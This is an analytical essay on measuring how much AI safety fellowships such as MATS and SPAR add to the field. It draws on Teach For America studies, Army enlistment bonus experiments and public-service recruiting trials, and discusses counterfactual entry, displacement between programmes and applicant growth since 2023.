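The strongest objection to a lottery is the one about mentors. The fear of getting worse fellows is harder to reconcile with MATS's own finding that ranking near the top is largely guesswork. A smaller lottery might satisfy both sides. Start-Up Chile's application system put companies with tied scores in random order. MATS could similarly ask each mentor whether any two candidates for their last place were equally good and, if so, choose between them at random. No mentor would have to take somebody they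 thought worse. With around 100 mentors, a round might yield a few dozen such pairs, and several rounds would make a respectable trial.

Kidd also doubted that the answer would be very useful. It might help MATS's staff decide whether to work on something else, or help funders compare fellowships with other ways of spending money, but many of the alternatives already have plenty of funding. The global health commenter thought a trial would also show how the programme helps. For example, it might show that fellows get more jobs than similar people but not better ones, and MATS could then change its programme.

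### The few people who matter most

Even a very large near-miss study would measure the effect only on people near the admission cutoff. A commenter who has worked on selection at ML4Good said that its bootcamps are mostly for the three best participants out of 15, who often achieve more than the other 12 combined. The commenter could not recall anyone from the bottom tenth of those admitted ending up in the top tenth. If so, evaluators would learn almost nothing about why the bootcamp is worth running by comparing the 15th candidate with the 16th.

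Thomas-Walters answered that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to have entered the field without help, so the programme's effect may be largest for people near the admission cutoff. She accepted that a study of those people is better for deciding whether to admit 70 people instead of 60 than for deciding whether the programme should exist.

Both sides could be right about the facts. Whether a fellowship does more good through its best applicant or the last one admitted depends on how unequal the value of their work is. If it raises the best applicant's chance of entering the field by 5 points and the last one's by 30, it does more good through the best applicant only if her work is more than six times as valuable. If one fellow in 60 accounts for half of a cohort's impact, as another commenter suggested might happen, her work is worth 59 times as much as the average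 of the others. Bringing her into the field a few months sooner could then matter more than any effect on applicants near the admission cutoff.

This argument assumes that selectors can recognise such people in advance. The senior researcher who looked back at 60 junior colleagues could not, and if the best people are often those who seemed merely good, some of them will fall just above or just below the line. But a study would still struggle to measure the programme's effect on them. With 60 people in each group, there might be one such person in each, or two in one and none in the other, and the result would depend mostly on how they happened to be split. A lottery would have the same problem. For someone like Marius Hobbhahn, an evaluator can learn more by asking his first colleagues at Apollo how else they might have met him.

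## What Teach For America, military recruiting and public-service hiring show

AI safety fellowships admit so few people that even a good study of one would detect only very large effects. Older recruitment programmes are large enough to allow better tests. Teach For America (TFA) places graduates as teachers in schools in poor American neighbourhoods for two years. It has received more than 680,000 applications since 1990 and trained 68,000 teachers, according to Education Next (2022). The American armed forces took in about 300,000 recruits a year in the 1980s. Both have let researchers vary their offers at random, and TFA has also let them follow rejected applicants.

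### Applicants who just missed Teach For America

TFA hopes that its alumni will keep working against educational inequality, much as MATS hopes that its fellows will stay in AI safety. Critics complain that many TFA teachers leave teaching as soon as their two years are up. Dobbie and Fryer (2015), in *The Impact of Voluntary Youth Service on Future Outcomes*, asked whether TFA teachers stay in education longer than they would have without the program.

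In 2007, Teach For America began to rank applicants by a single interview score, which made a regression discontinuity possible. Staff reviewed applicants near the cutoff again, so scoring just above it raised an applicant's chance of serving by only about 36 percentage points. Dobbie and Fryer surveyed the 2007 applicants a year or two after the successful ones had finished serving, and about 2,300 answered. They estimated that serving made people 43 percentage points more likely to be working in education.

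Among all respondents, 62% of TFA alumni and 24% of other applicants worked in education, a gap of 38 points. If TFA mostly picked people who were bound for education anyway, the gap should shrink close to the cutoff, as it did for early-career research grants. Instead, the estimate at the cutoff is slightly larger. Its margin of error is wide (roughly 17 to 69 points), but even the bottom of that range is a large effect.

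Other answers in the survey suggest why. Half of the people who had not served were interested in working in education, but only a quarter did. Among alumni, about 60% were interested and about 60% worked in education. Nearly nine in ten in each group would have chosen an urban teaching job over a finance job at the same salary. TFA seems to have changed what people did more than what they wanted to do. This fits the favourable reading of AI safety placement rates, that many able people are willing to do the work but have no way to enter the field.

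Only 31% of the 2007 applicants responded, and alumni responded more often than others. Dobbie and Fryer found no jump in the response rate at the cutoff, which is the most important check, though respondents just above it had somewhat lower college grades. Inertia may also explain part of the effect, since people who have taught for two years can simply stay on. Results were similar up to five years after service for applicants from 2003 to 2006, whom TFA chose by a different rule. That counts against inertia, but applicants in those years who met the admission rule were about ten percentage points more likely to answer the survey.

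Serving also changed what people believed. Dobbie and Fryer estimated that it made them 36 percentage points more likely to think that the achievement gap between rich and poor pupils is solvable. In *When Do the Advantaged See the Disadvantages of Others?*, Mo and Conn (2018) surveyed far more people, over 32,000, and found smaller changes. On 100-point scales, service raised belief that poverty results from an unfair society by about 7 points and lowered racial resentment by about 13. Alumni who forget that they once thought differently will give a programme too little credit in its surveys.

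Estimates of TFA's effects depend heavily on the comparison group. An earlier study by Doug McAdam and Cynthia Brandt compared alumni from the 1990s with people who had turned down a place. According to the student newspaper Chicago Maroon, they found that people who completed TFA were less active in civic life, gave less to charity and voted less. *Civilian national service programs can powerfully increase youth voter turnout*, which also draws on TFA applicants, reaches the opposite conclusion about voting. People who decline an offer usually have something else they would rather do, so a fellowship that compared its alumni with them could overestimate or underestimate its effect.

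### One sentence in an offer letter

Coffman, Featherstone and Kessler (2017), in *Can Social Information Affect What Job You Choose and Keep?*, experimented on people whom Teach For America had already admitted. They randomly chose about half of 6,685 offer letters and added a sentence saying that more than 84% of admitted applicants had joined the year before. The sentence raised the acceptance rate by about 1.8 percentage points, from 77.3% in the control group.

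The gap had grown to about 3 percentage points by the start of the second school year, when 58% of the control group were still teaching for TFA, so there is no sign that the people swayed by a single sentence soon dropped out. The statistical evidence is also stronger for the second-year gap than for the first.

The sentence influenced people who were undecided. It had no measurable effect on the quarter of admitted applicants who said they had been certain to join when the offer came, but it raised acceptances among the rest by 3 to 4 percentage points. It also had a larger effect on applicants whom interviewers had rated a weaker fit with TFA's aims, and no detectable effect on those with the best fit. A fellowship that selects for commitment to AI safety may therefore be choosing the people whose decisions it can influence least.

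Coffman and colleagues counted only people teaching for TFA, so some of those they persuaded might otherwise have taught elsewhere. TFA also admits applicants until it has filled a set number of places. If that number stays the same, a higher acceptance rate means TFA can make fewer offers, so the sentence changes who teaches but not how many. Persuading people at this stage adds to the total only if some places would otherwise stay empty.

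### Where the extra teachers came from

New TFA teachers have to pay for a move and a summer of training before they receive their first salary. Coffman, Conlon and colleagues (2019), in *Liquidity Affects Job Choice*, randomly increased the grants or loans that TFA offered to nearly 7,300 people who had asked for help with these costs. An extra $600 made those in the worst financial position more likely to join but did not change most people's decisions, and loans worked as well as grants. The neediest tenth had, on average, $241 in their current accounts and $6,500 of credit card debt.

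This experiment did not fully settle whether the money had produced new teachers or had drawn people to TFA from other routes into teaching. For *Liquidity for Teachers* (2023), the researchers and seven assistants therefore searched LinkedIn, school websites and other public sources for everyone in the experiment, including those who had never joined TFA. They found job information for 6,036 people. These are the results for the neediest tenth:

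| Outcome | Rise for each extra $100 | Compared with the rise in TFA starters |
|---|---|---|
| Started teaching through TFA | 1.80 points | 100% |
| Taught anywhere in the first year | 1.17 points | 65% |
| Taught anywhere in the second year | 0.70 points | 39% |
| Taught anywhere in the third year | 0.44 points (could be zero) | 24% |

Judging by TFA's own records, the money would appear to have added the full 1.80 points. About a third of that gain came from people who would have taught that year anyway, by another route. The effect then shrank further, partly because some of the extra recruits left. But 85% of the gain in TFA starters lasted to the end of the two-year programme, so another likely reason is that people in the control group found teaching jobs a year later. For them, the money would only have brought forward their entry into teaching.

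If these estimates are right, anyone relying on TFA's records would overstate the effect in the third year about fourfold. The figures are imprecise, and that effect is larger (0.64 points) if the analysis excludes people with missing data instead of assuming that they were not teaching. But no survey of TFA alumni could have revealed the overstatement, because the people who taught by another route were not alumni.

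The control group also gives a direct estimate of how many people would have come anyway. Among its neediest members, 61% started with TFA and at least 73% taught somewhere that year. So about a third of those who did not start with TFA taught elsewhere, even though all of them had been admitted and had asked for funding.

The researchers estimate that lending the money cost about $328 per extra year of teaching, which is cheap. But that figure applies only to the neediest tenth, and extra money for everyone else had no detectable effect. For AI safety fellowships, this suggests that raising every fellow's stipend would mostly pay people who would have come for less, whereas a loan to someone who cannot afford the deposit on a flat might determine whether they come.

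### New recruits, or the same recruits moved

A new Army infantryman may be someone who would not otherwise have enlisted. He may also have been about to join the Navy, become an Army mechanic, or enlist a few months later. Military researchers have tried to tell these cases apart, because an incentive that only shifts recruits between services, jobs or enlistment dates can look very successful to whoever receives them.

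*The Enlistment Bonus Experiment* (Polich, Dertouzos and Press, 1986) describes a test that Congress ordered and the research organisation RAND helped design. From July 1982 to June 1984, areas with 70% of the young population kept the existing bonus of $5,000 for recruits who signed up for four years in a hard-to-fill job, usually in combat. Areas with another 15% offered $8,000 instead, and the remaining areas offered $8,000 for four years or $4,000 for three. RAND assigned areas at random, within limits that kept the groups similar. Only recruits who had finished high school and scored in the upper half on an aptitude test were eligible for the bonuses.

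| Change compared with the $5,000 bonus | $8,000 for four years | $8,000 for four years or $4,000 for three |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified recruits joining the Army | +4.1% | +5.0% |
| Share of them choosing the bonus jobs | +31.7% | +41.5% |
| Qualified recruits in other Army jobs | −9.0% | −12.3% |

The bonus raised infantry recruitment by more than 30%, which would have looked like a great success to the officer responsible for it. Recruitment to the Army as a whole rose by only 4 or 5%, and chance could explain the lower figure. The larger bonus also persuaded people to sign up for longer. In areas that offered nothing extra for a three-year enlistment, it raised four-year commitments within the bonus jobs by about 15%. The Army had good reasons to want recruits to choose these jobs and serve longer, but neither change increased the number of people who enlisted.

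Even the 4 or 5% may include people who would otherwise have joined the Marines, since Polich and colleagues counted only Army enlistments. There is some evidence that incentives can increase the total number of people who enlist. An earlier RAND experiment found that more generous college funding brought the Army 9% more qualified recruits without harming the other services. *The Navy Enlistment Marketing Experiment* (1985) describes a year in which the Navy systematically varied its advertising and number of recruiters. More recruiters brought in more people, as did some kinds of advertising, and total military enlistments grew along with the Navy's.

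Incentives can also change when recruits start. CNA, a research organisation that works for the Navy, modelled how bonuses persuade nuclear recruits to start in off-peak months, which the Navy wants because it spreads out the demand for training. A fellowship that counted its entrants over a single year could mistake a similar shift for growth.

#### The price of paying people who were coming anyway

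Polich and colleagues calculated that in an average recruiting area, the Army would have to pay the extra $3,000 to about 15 or 16 people a month, only about three of whom would join because of it. The total of $46,500 comes to about $16,000 for each additional recruit. By their rough estimates, hiring more recruiters or buying more advertising would have cost well under $10,000 per additional recruit, because the Army would not also have had to pay people who were already going to join.

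This comparison somewhat understates the value of bonuses, which also filled the jobs the Army most needed to fill. The effects of advertising are also harder to estimate, because results may arrive months later and a campaign may achieve nothing until it reaches a certain size. Later RAND models of military advertising allow for such thresholds.

The same arithmetic applies to fellowships. Suppose a fellowship spends $40,000 per fellow, and one in five fellows would not otherwise have entered AI safety. Each extra entrant then costs $200,000, not counting any benefit to the other four.

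The experiment also showed that recruiters respond to incentives. Each had a monthly quota and eased off when volunteers became easier to find, so a 10% rise in the number of people willing to join would have produced only about 7% more enlistments unless the Army raised its quotas. Polich and colleagues corrected for this, so their estimate of 4 or 5% is what the Army could have gained if recruiters had worked just as hard. An AI safety organisation with two vacancies might likewise search less if candidates were easier to find, and still hire two people.

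Randomising alone does not make a study reliable, and not every military trial was as careful as this one. In *The Pitfalls of Manpower Experimentation*, Haggstrom (1975) presents an Army trial of shorter terms in the reserves as a particularly good example of how not to run an experiment.

### What caused the Army's recovery after 2022?

The Army's recent recruiting results show how hard it is to assign credit without an experiment. In the 2022 financial year, the Army aimed to enlist 60,000 people and fell about 15,000 short. It met its target in 2024 and met a higher one in 2025 several months early.

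Part of the apparent recovery came from a lower target. The Army aimed to recruit 55,000 people in 2024, and the number it enlisted would have fallen short of its 2022 target. But it still took in about 10,000 more people than in 2022.

One explanation is a preparatory course that the Army opened in August 2022 for people who had narrowly missed its academic or body-fat standards. About 13,000 recruits, roughly a quarter of the total, came through it in 2024. Another is that unemployment rose from about 3.6% in mid-2022 to 4.1% in mid-2024. Polich and colleagues estimated that when the unemployment rate rises by 10%, say from 4% to 4.4%, about 9% more qualified people enlist. If that still held, the rise in unemployment would account for nearly 6,000 extra recruits.

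Together, these two explanations would account for about 19,000 extra recruits, but the Army gained only 10,000. That is before counting any effect of the Army's new advertising or its changes to how recruiters work, which some people also credit. Some of the people on the course would probably have lost the weight or retaken the test on their own, and a relationship from the early 1980s, when unemployment was far higher, may no longer hold. Something else may also have reduced recruitment.

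The Army met its 2024 target before that year's presidential election. Donald Trump's return to office, which his supporters have credited with the recovery, may have helped in 2025 but cannot explain the earlier improvement. To separate the other causes, the Army could have introduced the course in some randomly chosen regions a year before the rest, as it did with bonuses in 1982.

### Who responds to better pay and prospects

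When the Mexican government recruited public servants to work in poor areas in 2011, it randomly assigned recruitment sites to advertise a salary of either 5,000 or 3,750 pesos a month. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) reports that the higher salary attracted applicants who did better on intelligence tests, and found no sign that they cared less about public service. People were also more likely to accept the better-paid job. The paper estimates that a 10% rise in pay would increase the number willing to take the job by about 20%.

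*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf et al., 2020) studied recruitment for a new type of community health worker in Zambia. Posters emphasised a career in the health service in some districts and helping the community in others. All the recruits then had the same job with the same prospects, so differences in their work should reflect who had applied and been hired. The career posters attracted applicants who were less public-spirited on average, but the most able of them, who got the jobs, were as public-spirited as anyone else. These recruits made 29% more household visits, and child malnutrition fell by 25% compared with the other districts.

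These two studies are more about the quality of recruits than the size of the field. Zambia had a set number of jobs to fill, so the posters could improve health only by changing who filled them. A recruitment campaign can therefore do a lot of good that a headcount wouldn't measure, because it doesn't have to add anybody.

The results from Mexico and Zambia are mildly reassuring for anyone who worries that advertising high salaries or prestige will fill AI safety with careerists. But an ambitious health worker in Zambia would move up within the health service, whereas an ambitious AI safety researcher might move to a better-paid job building more capable AI.

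### How far the comparison with AI safety goes

| | TFA | US Army, early 1980s | MATS, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Size** | 46,000 applicants for just over 4,000 places in 2010 | More than 100,000 recruits a year | 2,203 applicants, 126 initial offers |
| **Pay** | A normal teacher's salary | A soldier's pay, plus any bonus | A stipend for living expenses |
| **Commitment** | Two years | Two to four years | About ten weeks |
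| **Job afterwards** | Can often stay in teaching | Can re-enlist | Must find a post |
| **How well known** | More than 5% of final-year students applied at over 130 colleges | Known to nearly everyone | Little known outside AI circles |

The movement of recruits between employers is probably the finding that applies best to AI safety. It appeared in two randomised experiments on very different groups, and it requires only that people have several similar options. AI safety applicants often do, since a fifth of the fellows in one large set of alumni profiles had done more than one fellowship. The size of the effect is less likely to carry over. Army recruits could easily switch between jobs because the same office offered them all. AI safety offers fewer ways in than teaching does, but its programmes compete for a much smaller group of people. An evaluator should therefore assume that some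 of the people a programme gained would otherwise have joined similar programmes, and look up what its rejected applicants did next to find out how many.

Evidence from TFA on persuasion at the offer stage is also a fairly good guide for AI safety, because a talented graduate choosing between TFA and a consulting firm is in much the same position as one choosing between a safety fellowship and a technology company. A small nudge, such as an extra sentence in the offer, would probably raise acceptance by a few percentage points, nearly all of it among undecided people. AI safety programmes will have to rely on this estimate because they could not measure the effect themselves. To detect a rise of 1.8 points reliably, a fellowship with TFA's acceptance rate would need to make more than 8,000 offers with the extra sentence and as many without it.

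The lasting career change that Dobbie and Fryer found is the most impressive result, but it is the weakest guide to how large an effect to expect in AI safety. TFA gave people a full-time job for two years, which is closer to a long residency or a first job in AI safety than to a ten-week fellowship, let alone an online course. TFA also recruits people with no previous interest in teaching, whereas most applicants to safety fellowships have already sought out the subject. If 60% of near-miss applicants entered AI safety anyway, a fellowship could raise the figure by at most 40 points, less than TFA's 43. If it recruited the same share as TFA of those who would otherwise have stayed out (43 out of roughly 76), the rise would be about 23 points. The TFA result does show that a highly selective programme can change careers on a large scale, so selectivity alone doesn't prove that recruits would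 have come anyway.

The availability of jobs also limits the analogy. *Liquidity for Teachers* cites a conservative estimate of 36,000 unfilled teaching posts in the United States, with another 163,000 filled by underqualified teachers, so an extra teacher will often take a job that no qualified teacher would otherwise have done. AI safety has far fewer posts, and an extra candidate may only increase competition for them.

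## How public attention to AI risk since 2023 changes the baseline

The people Teach For America and the Army tried to recruit already knew about teaching and military service, but AI safety was much more obscure. BlueDot Impact's founders recall wanting to work on it at Cambridge in 2021 and finding no courses, no career paths and few people to talk to. At that time, a capable person might have heard of the work only through a student group or a borrowed book. If people now hear of it from the news, more of them may enter the field without a programme's help, so an old estimate of its impact may be too high.

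OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. In May, the heads of several leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By 2026, BlueDot was calling AI safety "a front-page issue" in its advertising for an event, *State of AI Safety 2026*, and people were canvassing for political candidates who cared about the issue.

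The change was more gradual than these dates suggest. *Diary of a Doomer* says that concern about extinction had been growing throughout its author's 12 years in the field, and that it had seemed to be going mainstream before. Differences between recruits from before and after 2023 may therefore come partly from a longer trend.

### The case that outreach now adds less

SPAR, a remote research programme run by Kairos, received 6,000 applications for its autumn 2026 round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Kairos (2026) says that many applicants traced their interest to recent events, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos model and an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. These applicants did not need a reading group to persuade them that AI might be dangerous.

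Routes into the field are also easier to find. OpenAI (2026) announced a safety fellowship on its website in April. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* sorts several dozen programmes by how much experience they require, from hackathons that anyone can join to competitive full-time fellowships. Low pay is less of an obstacle too. Kairos was offering $105,000 to $145,000 for generalist roles, and up to $200,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area. People who can find such jobs through a web search may not need a career adviser to point them out.

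Finally, many programmes already have far more applicants than places. Pivotal, which runs a research fellowship, typically accepts around 3% of applicants and estimates that similar programmes accept 1 to 5%. At these rates, a campaign that brings a fellowship another hundred applicants will mostly produce more rejections. It helps only if some of the new applicants are better than the people who would otherwise have got in, or if they find another way into the field after being turned down.

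### The case that it adds as much or more

Many people who hear about AI risk never think of working on it, including people with relevant skills. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% of whom named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety, so years of headlines had evidently not taught them what an introductory course would.

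The headlines may also put some people off. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that people avoid reminders of their own death, and finds little strong evidence that the warnings of 2023 increased public interest in regulating AI. A student who reads that AI could kill everyone does not learn what a safety researcher does day to day, or whether a biologist or a civil servant could help.

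Even people who want to help often don't know where to go. AI Safety Support, an organisation that assisted newcomers, once surveyed people interested in the field. In a comment on *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, a former staff member recalled that somewhere between 20% and 70% of respondents wanted some kind of help that already existed. The range is from memory and the survey predates many of today's programmes, but even 20% would be a lot of people whom an adviser could have helped with a single email each.

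The same problem showed up in 2026 among experienced professionals. The Lateral Workshop, a three-day programme for people moving into AI safety in mid-career, received over 700 applications for its first cohort. In *Lateral Workshop applications*, Jacob writes that most of the near misses and weaker applications came from people who had not absorbed the field's priorities, and that the organisers interviewed nearly everyone who could explain those priorities clearly. Jacob did not think the priorities would take long to learn, so it looks as if a short course could teach them.

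Crowding also weakens the argument that a fellowship added little because its recruits could have joined another programme. Suppose ten fellowships have 50 places each and all of them turn away good applicants. If one closes, its 50 fellows might all get into the other nine, but they would take the places of 50 other people. Each fellow could truthfully say "I would have gone somewhere else", but the field would still train 50 fewer people. When programmes had empty places, fellows who went elsewhere would have displaced nobody, so the fellowship had added very little.

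### What happens when awareness triples

The two cases are partly about different kinds of recruitment, as a small example shows. Suppose 10,000 people could do good AI safety work, 1,000 of them have heard the arguments for it, and 10% of those 1,000 would enter the field without help. A fellowship takes 50 of the 1,000 and raises each one's chance of entering from 10% to 40%, so it adds 50 × 0.3 = 15 people to the field. Separately, 100 of the 10,000, chosen at random, attend introductory talks. Ten of them already know the arguments. The other 90 now have a 10% chance of entering, so the talks add 9 people.

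If awareness triples and the share who find a route unaided stays at 10%, the fellowship still adds 15 people, because each fellow's baseline is unchanged. The talks add 7, because 30 of the 100 listeners have already heard the arguments. If the share who find a route unaided also doubles to 20%, the fellowship adds only 50 × 0.2 = 10 people, but the talks add 14.

| | At first | Awareness triples | Awareness triples and the unaided share doubles |
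|---|---|---|---|
| **Capable people who know the arguments** | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| **Share who find a route unaided** | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| **People who enter unaided** | 100 | 300 | 600 |
| **Interested people left outside** | 900 | 2,700 | 2,400 |
| **Added by a fellowship for 50** | 15 | 15 | 10 |
| **Added by talks to 100 people** | 9 | 7 | 14 |

The talks do best in the last column because the people they interest are more likely to manage the rest alone when routes are clear. This advantage disappears if nearly everyone has already heard the arguments. If 9,000 of the 10,000 had heard them, the talks would add only 2 people, even with the unaided share at 20%.

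The fellowship would report the same placement rate in all three columns, because 20 of its 50 alumni enter the field in each. Its impact could fall by a third and its staff would see no change in that rate.

The example assumes that the fellowship draws from the pool at random and can always raise a fellow's chance of entering the field to 40%, but either assumption could be wrong. With three times as many applicants, selectors can choose keener people, whose baseline may be well above the average even if the average has not moved. But new jobs could help fellows as well as everyone else. If fellows' chance of entering rose to 50% while the unaided share rose to 20%, the fellowship would again add 15 people.

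### What the applicant numbers show

The longest published run of figures comes from MATS, whose *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) counts completed applications for five rounds. Summer rounds attract more people than winter ones, so the fairest comparison is with the same season a year earlier.

| MATS round | Completed applications | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
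| **Summer 2024** | 1,184 | – |
| **Winter 2024–25** | 878 | – |
| **Summer 2025** | 1,454 | +23% |
| **Winter 2025–26** | 1,296 | +48% |
| **Summer 2026** | 2,210 | +52% |

Growth in applications has sped up, and people reapplying cannot account for all of it. MATS counted 1,633 first-time applicants in summer 2026, more than its total number of applicants in summer 2025. The series starts well after ChatGPT's release, though, so it does not cover the first wave of attention.

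MATS concludes that its applicants are slowly becoming less credentialed, but its table shows the opposite for the first four rounds. The share whose highest degree was a bachelor's fell from 44% to 35%, while the doctoral share rose from 20% to 28%. The doctoral share then appears to drop to 8% in summer 2026, but the education shares for that round add up to only 75%. Because a quarter of the applicants are missing from the table, the 8% can't be compared with earlier figures.

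Applications to SPAR rose faster, but it is easier to apply to a part-time remote programme on impulse. Kairos says that many more of the applications now seem low-quality, and that the number of good ones has risen more slowly. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of the earlier 2,400 applications were strong, and an eighth of the later 6,000. Strong applications would then have risen by 56%, from 480 to 750, while the total rose by 150%.

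Kairos expected to accept well over 500 people from the 6,000 applications, or perhaps one in eleven. An applicant's write-up, *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), put the acceptance rate for an earlier round at around 18%. So SPAR seems to have become about twice as hard to get into, even though it was expanding quickly (it expected a little over 200 participants in autumn 2025).

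None of these series measures the baseline directly. One person who applies to six fellowships is counted six times across the field, and people may apply to more of them as the odds of acceptance get worse. Language models have also made applications easier to write. Jacob says applications produced by language models did consistently worse at the Lateral Workshop. Even a perfect count of interested people would not show how many would have entered the field without a programme.

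Growth in applications need not raise the chance that an interested person would have entered the field anyway, and could even lower it. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote that applications to be a fellow were growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of working researchers was growing only 1.25-fold. After two years at those rates, there would be 3.2 times as many applicants and 1.6 times as many researchers. If openings grew in line with the number of researchers, each applicant's chance of getting one would have roughly halved. Kidd's growth rate for applications is higher than any in MATS's recent figures, so this may overstate the drop.

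### What field growth and polls can add

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 1,100 people were working full time on AI safety in 2025, 600 on technical work and 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. The same author's 2022 estimate was 400. The two estimates imply growth of about 40% a year, but the paper's fitted curve for technical staff rises by only 21% a year, partly because it assumes that each organisation always had its current number of staff. This assumption inflates the staff counts for early years and hides growth within organisations.

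A commenter at a university research centre pointed out that the count covers only people at organisations that say they work on AI safety, so it misses academics and others who do similar work elsewhere. This matters for the baseline because someone who moves into safety research within an ordinary computer science department has probably had less help from recruiters than someone who joins a safety organisation through MATS.

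More recent figures are rougher. BlueDot Impact's *Startup studio* puts the field at about 2,000 people. In an interview BlueDot Impact published in October 2026, its chief executive, Dewi Erwan, said "something like two to three thousand" people were working full time on making AI go well. The field may have doubled in a year, or Erwan may only have been counting more kinds of work.

Growth in the field after 2023 would not prove that public attention caused it, because recruitment was expanding at the same time. BlueDot Impact's first AI safety course had 400 participants in 2022. Across all its subjects, BlueDot trained 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. Either ChatGPT or BlueDot could explain the same growth. It is also not clear that growth sped up. The number of people in non-technical work seems to have grown faster from around 2023, but the growth analysis found that a straight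 line fitted the whole period from 2010 to 2025 well.

Polls are further removed from the decision to change careers. Kidd says they show growing public concern about AI safety. This is compatible with the finding that the 2023 warnings did little to raise interest in regulation, since people can worry about AI without wanting to read about policy. A person who tells a pollster that AI worries them may be thinking of their job or of faked videos. To be useful here, a poll would have to ask people with relevant skills whether they had considered working on AI safety and whether they knew how to start.

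There is little evidence on where recent entrants first heard of AI risk. Kairos's remark about recent events gives no percentages and concerns applicants, most of whom Kairos will reject. A commenter inferred from the timing of replies that about half of the respondents to AI Safety Support's older survey came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. The timing shows who answered after Miles mentioned the survey, not necessarily how they first heard of AI risk.

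### Which stages have become more valuable?

Introducing people to AI risk is the part of recruitment that public attention can most closely replace, so programmes that mainly tell people AI could be dangerous have probably lost some of their value. The loss should be greatest among computer science students, who can hardly avoid the subject, and smaller among people such as civil servants, who may have heard of the risk but not of any job they could do to reduce it. A talk about what the work involves could still be useful to both groups.

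Helping interested people act is more likely to have gained value. Kairos thinks short in-person workshops are the best way it knows to move people who have already encountered the ideas into full-time work, and it planned six workshops of about 30 people each between June and November 2026. Kairos runs these workshops and was raising money for them, so it isn't a neutral judge. But its view fits Bergal's suggestion that meeting others does more than reading to make AI safety seem like a possible career.

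Training has probably kept its value because news stories attract beginners much faster than they produce people who can teach them. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described many talented juniors and too few senior people to supervise them. If so, extra mentoring places would add more than extra publicity. But by Kidd's figures, applications to be a MATS mentor were growing 2.2-fold a year, faster than applications to be a fellow, so the shortage may be of mentors whose judgement employers trust.

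The same interviews suggest that employers rely heavily on references from people they know. A fellowship can therefore help by identifying good applicants and vouching for them, even if it teaches them little. This selection is more valuable when there are more applicants, but also easier to get wrong. The applicant who reported SPAR's acceptance rate was at first rejected by every project, and got in only after two mentors who had interviewed them wrote to ask what had happened. Better selection may raise the quality of the field without adding anyone to it, so an evaluator should count it toward the value of each year's work, not as additional people entering the field.

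Kidd argues that this kind of filtering answers the worry that mass outreach will dilute the field, because outreach can attract everyone while later programmes keep high standards. Filtering does maintain standards among the people admitted, but it takes staff time, and expanding the programmes has drawbacks too. *On revolutionary love in AI safety* argues that as training schemes grow, the people running them become less connected to the research they are training others to do. If so, a programme could expand to meet demand and do less for each participant.

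Advising rejected applicants may be the cheapest way to bring more people into the field. SPAR's latest round alone must have produced more than 5,000 rejections. If they went to 5,000 different people, and a useful letter raised each person's chance of entering the field by one percentage point, the letters would add 50 people, assuming there was work for them. Nobody has measured the effect of such a letter. But *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* found that the letters programmes send could be much improved. Almost half of those it examined recommended BlueDot, which is little use to someone who has already taken BlueDot's courses. ML4Good had seven versions for different kinds of applicant, including one that invited overqualified people to apply as teachers.

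### Why older recruits are a poor guide to new ones

Most of the influences in the 2023 survey of people in the field date from before ChatGPT, so the results probably overstate how much recruiters matter today in introducing people to AI risk. Someone who learned about AI risk from a university group in 2019 might otherwise have gone years without hearing of it, which would not happen to a student today because the news covers it.

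For later stages, the correction could go either way. People who found an obscure field in 2019 were often unusually determined, and determined people tend to need less help. Someone drawn in last month by a news story may be more like the undecided applicants to Teach For America, whose decisions a single sentence could change. If the new applicants are less committed, their baselines could be lower than those of the survey respondents, and programmes could make more difference to them. They might also lose interest sooner, which would reduce the researcher-years gained.

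BlueDot's study of its 2022 course has a related problem, because ChatGPT came out between the application forms and the follow-up. Some of the 20 people who had no plans to enter AI safety in 2022 might have made such plans in 2023 without the course, because AI was getting so much public attention.

The most useful replacement would be a record of what happens to rejected applicants, by year of application. If 20% of the strong applicants MATS rejected in 2024 were working in the field 18 months later, and the figure for those rejected in 2026 was 30%, the baseline for people like them would have risen. The comparison would be fair only if the two groups were equally strong. MATS changed its selection process in summer 2026, so it would need to score a sample of old applications with the new rubric. The 2026 figure will not be available until around the end of 2027.

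Programmes could collect other data immediately by asking people on application forms when and where they first heard of AI risk, what they have done about it since, and which other programmes they are applying to. Repeating these questions every round would show whether the answers are changing. Employers could ask new staff the same questions, which would include people who came without going through any programme.

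Programmes would have to match their records to count people instead of applications. Kairos is piloting a database called Talent Commons, in which programmes share information about participants and job applicants who consent, and hopes it will also help track the impact of recruitment. The database could show how many of SPAR's 6,000 applications came from people who had also applied to MATS or Pivotal, and what happened to those all three rejected. It would still miss anyone who read about AI risk in the news and never applied for anything. To count those people, researchers would have to survey a random sample of, say, final-year computer science students every year and follow them into their first jobs.

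## Valuing earlier entry when time may be short

Ryan Kidd defends MATS by saying that it mainly aims to speed people into AI safety careers, not to be the sole reason they get hired, though Kidd thinks it was for some alumni. This is why MATS picks the strongest applicants it can find, even if they are also the most likely to enter the field anyway. Kidd argued that these people presumably had no quicker way in, because MATS pays modestly and has less prestige than a full-time offer from a safety organisation, so anyone who could get hired immediately would do that instead. This plausibly shows that they couldn't get such a job when they accepted a place at MATS, but not how long they would otherwise have waited for one.

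A count of researcher-years, unlike a count of extra entrants, includes the effect of the grant and fellowship that made Julian Hazell useful in AI governance sooner. But the evaluator needs to know how much time they saved him, and Hazell gave Bergal no figure.

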